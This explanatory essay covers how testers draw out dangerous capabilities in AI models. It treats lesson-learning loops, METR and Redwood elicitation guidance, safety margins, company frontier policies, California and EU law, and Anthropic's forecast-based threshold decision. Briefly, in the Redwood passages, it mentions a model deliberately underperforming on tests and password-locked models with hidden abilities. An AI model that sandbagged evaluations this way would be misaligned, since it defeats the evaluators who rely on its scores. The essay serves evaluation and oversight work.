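The studies of Training-Free GRPO, GEPA and ACE ran their methods on maths, web search, simulated apps, finance and other harmless work, and none used a test for dangerous capabilities. Another group may have run such a test, and developers may have unpublished results, but these studies alone don't show whether a cheap library would take any model past a real threshold. In June 2026, Goemans and colleagues asked for more research on how much non-model gains help systems cross dangerous capability thresholds.

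The gains seem most likely to carry over to hacking, because an agent can practise on simulated networks any number of times, a program can check whether it got in, and it can learn from error messages why many of its attempts failed. The closest evidence is from SkillsBench, where cybersecurity was among the areas that gained most from written skills. But human experts wrote those skills, and the tasks were ordinary professional work.

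Lessons from practice are harder to get for biological weapons. A model can write a plausible protocol in a minute, but finding out whether it works takes a laboratory and perhaps weeks, so an agent can't make 1,500 attempts in an afternoon. Practice on written exam questions would take little time, though some of the resulting lessons might be about passing exams. An expert who writes down for novices where they tend to go wrong is a more worrying source of lessons than practice.

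## What can evaluators, developers and regulators do about it?

Evaluators could run a published lesson-learning method on their own dangerous-capability tests before reporting that a model is below a threshold. They would still have to decide how much elicitation is enough, how to treat the failures that remain and when to test again.

### METR's guidelines

METR's guidelines explain how to estimate what a model could do after moderate further improvement, without testers making every improvement themselves. Testers divide their tasks into a development set, on which they improve the agent, and a held-out test set for the final score. They begin by training the model to follow instructions and use tools. They also let it reason in writing, run commands and handle tasks too long for its context window. If they have several versions of the agent, they run the best one on the test set.

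The testers then read the agent's failures and sort them by how easily someone could fix them:

| Type of failure | Example | Treatment on the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent's software cuts off the task instructions | Fix it and rerun, or count the run as a success |
| Real | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Leave it as a failure |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix it like a spurious failure, or leave whatever remains after work on the development set |

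A spurious failure has a simple fix that also works on nearly all other tasks. Refusals count as spurious because a little fine-tuning can probably remove them. A failure caused by a trade-off is easy to fix on any one task, but the same fix may hurt performance on others. For example, an agent told to check its work less may finish a long task but make careless mistakes on a short one.

Testers should also try to reduce the real failures, but only on the development set. They can stop once they have fixed the spurious failures and dealt with every other major type of failure. If new causes of failure keep appearing, they can also stop after tackling the five biggest.

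Sorting real failures from spurious ones takes judgement, and mistakes can easily change a score as much as a library of lessons does. Suppose an agent solves 18 of 40 test tasks, or 45%. If the testers judge four of its failures spurious and count them as solved, the score rises to 55%, but if two of those four were real, it should be 50%. METR's *Resources* page acknowledges that such mistakes can make a score too high or too low. The guidelines therefore suggest that a third party read the transcripts and check the sorting. A score that falls after the testers exclude or repeat some runs is a warning sign, since a developer may want its model to look weak.

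At the end of testing, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and that they don't expect another team to do significantly better. METR suggests having another team try later to check this. Testers who have never tried a method like ACE or GEPA can't make that declaration with much confidence.

METR hopes that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published the guidelines, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

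### Adding a lesson-learning loop

An automated loop fits into the development stage, where it can take over some of the work of reading failures and trying fixes. One way to do it is as follows:

1. The testers divide the tasks into practice, selection and test sets. Tasks that share a network, a codebase or a trick go into the same set.
2. The agent practises and writes a library several times from scratch, because a single learning run can be unusually lucky or unlucky.
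3. The testers choose the library that does best on the selection set, then freeze it along with the rest of the set-up.
4. The agent attempts the test tasks with and without the library, on the same budget.
5. The testers read the remaining failures and sort them into METR's three types.

A library doesn't fit neatly into those types. METR treats a failure as spurious if one piece of text, added to the prompt for every task, would supply the missing fact, such as the current date or how the agent's tools work. If the agent lacks a hint that only certain tasks need, the failure is real. By this rule, forgetting to convert units is probably spurious, and not knowing about the shop's 50-order limit is real. But a library is a single text that can hold dozens of task-specific hints, so it seems more sensible to ask how the agent got the hint. A hint belongs in the library if it came from practice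 that an attacker could also do, but not if the testers found it by reading a test transcript.

Learning dangerous tasks could cost far more than the $18 that Tencent spent on maths lessons. In AISI's study of hacking with large token budgets, an attempt cost about $10 on average. At that price, 1,500 practice attempts would cost $15,000, and three separate learning runs of that size $45,000. A single pass through 90 practice tasks, as in the light version of ACE, would cost $900. Measuring the gain on 40 test tasks, with eight attempts at each in both conditions, would add $6,400. On a test as long as Zero Energy, where GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run cost $168, 1,500 attempts would cost about $250,000.

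Good practice tasks may be harder to find than funding. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months on Zero Energy alone, and METR had only a few tasks at the difficult end of its collection. A tester with 12 realistic tasks can't spare many for practice. Older or easier tasks could serve instead, though the lessons might not transfer.

The loop can use the answers to practice tasks but must never see the answers to test tasks. Searching the frozen library for names, passwords and phrases from the test will catch direct copying. Repairs during the test can leak answers less obviously, because a tester who has just watched the agent fail might add a seemingly general reminder that happens to point to the solution. It is safer to repair the software, leave the library alone and rerun the task. METR also warns against training a model on test solutions, and against dismissing a high score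 as memorised without specific evidence, such as long verbatim quotations.

Some attackers can practise on the target itself. To represent them, testers can let the agent keep notes between attempts, but it should get only the feedback an attacker would see. For instance, it could learn that a password had failed, but not that the evaluator had marked its plan correct. Testers should label this result separately, because a score after ten attempts at the same network means something different from a score on a new network.

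A good library of hacking lessons would itself be dangerous, so testers can publish the size of the gain and keep the lessons private.

### How hard should testers try?

Nobody can complete a search for the highest score that any method could reach. Goemans and colleagues suggest a more limited question: what could an actor with given resources elicit in a given time? In the notation used so far, this is

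S(m | A) = the highest S(m, e, b) among the methods e and budgets b within reach of actor A.

The same model can be below a danger threshold when used by a novice with $500 and a free weekend, and above it when used by a group with five specialists, $1 million and a year.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already describes actors of this kind. One threshold covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known types of chemical or biological weapons. Another covers helping a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, make new types. Testers could use these descriptions to decide how much effort to put into elicitation, though they would still have to guess how good such people are at getting the most from a model.

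Redwood Research's condition for an upper bound on misuse is that the testers elicit at least as well as the people they stand in for. Evaluators can use this condition to check whether a test was strong enough. Redwood calls this human-bounding elicitation and sees it mostly as a comparison of labour and skill between the attackers and the red team that plays them. For example, three attackers who work for six months put in 18 person-months, while ten testers who work for one month put in 10. The testers would have to make up the difference with skill, better tools or a head start.

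With lesson-learning methods, the number of practice attempts matters as well as the skill of the people running them. An attacker with $20,000 can buy 2,000 hacking attempts at $10 each and have a model write down what it learns. A more skilled red team that made only 300 attempts might end up with a worse set of lessons.

When someone publishes a better scaffold, both attackers and the red team can use it, so Redwood expects the red team to remain a fair match for lone attackers. But no red team can match the entire research community over several years, so Redwood applies the bound only while the model and its surroundings stay the same, and wants developers to repeat the test as methods improve. Repeating the test works if the model stays secure on the developer's servers, but not if its weights are downloadable.

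Redwood separates this from generalization-bounding elicitation, which addresses the possibility that real use could bring out dangerous behaviour that the test didn't. For example, prompting alone can fail to reveal what a model can do if it deliberately underperforms.

Redwood also worries about more ordinary failures. A model may do better with strategies no human would choose. On RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Prompts based on how a human expert works could therefore hold a model back. Lessons drawn from the model's own attempts partly avoid this problem, so it is worth adding an automated loop even when the red team is excellent.

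Testers can check their elicitation method on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability they already know. Both METR and Redwood recommend this kind of check. If the method fails to recover the ability, it is too weak, but Redwood points out that a method that succeeds may still miss abilities nobody has observed.

### Curves, margins and repeat tests

A single score doesn't show what a little more effort would have achieved. Testers can instead report a grid of scores, as in these invented results for a hacking agent, in percent:

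| Set-up | $1 per attempt | $10 per attempt | $100 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 20 | 31 | 39 |
| Better scaffold | 28 | 40 | 49 |
| Better scaffold and lessons | 35 | 45 | 51 |

If the threshold is 50%, the agent crosses it only with lessons and $100 per attempt. A tester who stopped at $10 would have reported 45% at most. The lessons add 7 points at the lowest budget but only 2 at the highest, possibly because the gains from lessons and spending overlap. In the bottom row, the last tenfold increase in spending still added 6 points, so 51% is unlikely to be the limit.

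Such curves are limited to methods someone has tried. No curve drawn with the original CyberSecEval 2 set-up would have predicted the jump from 5% to 71% that came with a new scaffold. Goemans and colleagues think forecasts are most promising for spending on inference, which follows fairly regular trends. They expect gains from scaffolds and other systems to be harder to extrapolate. Even the starting point is hard to establish for gains from secret data or equipment.

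A safety margin has to allow for the elicitation gap and for progress before the next test. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which should flag a model that may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. If T is the threshold, g the elicitation gap, r the monthly progress in points and n the number of months between tests, then

alert score = T − g − r × n.

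With a threshold of 60%, a gap of 5 points and progress of 2 points a month, a developer should act at 49% if it tests every three months and at 43% if it tests every six. A lower alert score will trigger more false alarms, which are burdensome if the response resembles OpenAI's restrictions on Astra.

The hardest number to find is g. Developers can estimate it from past tests by recording how much a second team improved on earlier scores. If five such attempts gained 1, 2, 2, 4 and 9 points, a margin of 5 would have been too small once. But five cases are few, and the next method may gain more than any of them.

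Anthropic's early experience shows how rough these margins can be. Its original policy called for a safety buffer equivalent to a sixfold increase in scale. When the company reviewed the policy's first year in October 2024, it found that it hadn't designed its tests in one area to establish that buffer, and that its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests also lacked basic elicitation, such as asking for step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers.

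Anthropic wrote at the time that the risk of substantial under-elicitation was low. In a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, an employee who had worked on the policy clarified that there had been "significant under-elicitation", but that the models were so far below the thresholds that better elicitation was unlikely to take them across. This argument is reasonable for models well below a threshold but becomes weaker as models approach it.

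The same review describes a conflict between testing often and testing well. Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were improving their elicitation. It then lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work. Under the alert formula, the longer interval requires a larger margin unless the extra time reduces the elicitation gap enough to offset the increase.

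Developers can also retest whenever a promising method appears, as Goemans and colleagues suggest. They recommend watching agent leaderboards, code-sharing sites and research papers, and exchanging information about threats. Nobody can repeat every test for every new paper, so a developer could first try the method on a small set of tasks, using the model closest to a threshold, and run the full evaluation only if the gain looked real. With only 50 tasks, this screening test would need repeated attempts at each to detect a gain of 5 points. It would also miss any method that its inventor kept secret.

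### What company policies and laws ask for

Of the twelve company policies in METR's comparison, nine address how often to run evaluations, while seven contain commitments on elicitation, meaning how hard the company tries to draw out a model's capabilities.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy calls for a risk report every three to six months. Between reports, Anthropic also publishes an analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. A new way of prompting an existing model triggers neither analysis. Each report can describe the situation as of a date up to 30 days before publication. If someone published a powerful method the day after that cut-off, about seven months could pass before a regular report had to take it into account, though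 Anthropic could test the method sooner.

In the policy, Anthropic promises "significant effort" in investigating the case for risk. But the policy's rules for risk reports set no minimum level of elicitation, and Anthropic writes that it can't yet give very specific details about which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Google DeepMind's April 2026 framework covers elicitation in more detail. The company aims to test models with suitable scaffolding, inference compute and other additions, so that the results also cover the systems people are likely to build. Because it accepts that others may put far more effort into elicitation than it does, it concludes that its tests should be conservative. This approach is fairly close to the standard Goemans and colleagues propose, but it doesn't set a budget for the attacker or the tester.

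Google DeepMind fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release, with a possible exception for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. A later version needs another assessment only if its abilities have grown materially and the growth could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. A user-written library doesn't create a new version, so it wouldn't trigger this rule, though the company could still learn of it through monitoring after release or outside evaluations. The framework also lets the company move an alert threshold after a model reaches it, if the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This may be the right response to a false alarm, but outsiders need to see the company's reasons to judge whether it has corrected an error or weakened its standard.

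OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit the new laws in California and Europe. It still bases its decisions on its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company reached its conclusion about Astra after only a few days of internal tests and announced it the next day. The "cannot rule out" standard it used acts as an unquantified safety margin, because a score just below the threshold is no longer enough to rule out a capability if better elicitation could plausibly raise it above the threshold.

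These written commitments are weak by the standards of older industries. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve companies against 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. In risk analysis and evaluation, the median was 17%, and a company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure in the four areas graded. The grades cover what companies had promised by December 2025, not what they did, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since revised their frameworks.

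Stelling and colleagues note that better scaffolding can require new safeguards even if the model stays the same. They also criticise phrases such as "as appropriate", which make it hard to tell whether a company has kept a promise. Google DeepMind's promise of "appropriate scaffolding" has this problem. An outside reviewer could more easily check a promise to use the best published agent, spend at least $50 per attempt and retest within 60 days of a major new method.

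California's SB 53 makes this wording important. The frameworks it requires must cover internal use of models as well as public releases. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues consider it legally unclear what counts as a violation. The law's effect on elicitation therefore depends a lot on what each company promises, which gives cautious legal departments a reason to keep those promises vague.

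The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose systemic risks, and signing the code of practice is one way to show compliance. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework that meets the code's criteria, so they have less freedom to set their own terms than in California. Goemans and colleagues note that the code also requires monitoring after release. This could reveal that users are getting much more from a model than its testers did.

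Regulators could improve on both systems without requiring every developer to use the same elicitation method. They could ask each developer to state what kind of attacker its tests represent and to report the date, methods and budgets of the tests, along with the gain from a standard lesson-learning run. Writing a particular method into law would be riskier, because it could be out of date within a year and developers might not try any others.

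### Anthropic's decision based on a forecast

In November 2026, Anthropic decided that it had met a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, before its current models had demonstrably met it. Under Anthropic's policy, the company meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation dramatically accelerates AI progress.

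For the second route, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, or two years' worth in one. If a normal year brings the equivalent of a ninefold increase in scale, a year at double the rate brings about an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). Progress is compared with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

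The February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) tied the threshold to whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year. The July version also counts progress that the company only expects.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, traces the decision through Anthropic's filings for its stock market listing. On October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. A week later, it added that this had happened before. On November 9, its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. The next day, the company stated that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single model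 and the second is about where the company's research is heading.

The earlier evidence had been very close to the threshold. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the report's private version and thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. A safety margin of 2% would have been enough to require action.

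This threshold doesn't depend on a benchmark, so the usual elicitation gap matters less. Anthropic's researchers use its models every day and want to get as much from them as they can. Google DeepMind makes a similar argument about its thresholds for machine-learning research. It doesn't expect any other group to put much more effort into such research than it does, so it may use its own progress as evidence. Neither company could measure the risk of biological weapons this way.

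Acting on a forecast can remove the delay between reaching a threshold and detecting it, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Anthropic's filing omits the names of the future models, the acceleration Anthropic expects from them and the date. METR has listed forecasts for future models among the material it couldn't publish because of Anthropic's redactions. Anthropic said it made the redactions to avoid helping other developers move faster.

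A developer could apply the same "observe or expect" rule to elicitation, adding safeguards when it expects users to push an existing model over a threshold, even if its own testers haven't yet managed to. It would have little basis for predicting the effect of lessons and scaffolds unless it had first measured how much they improve performance on dangerous tasks.
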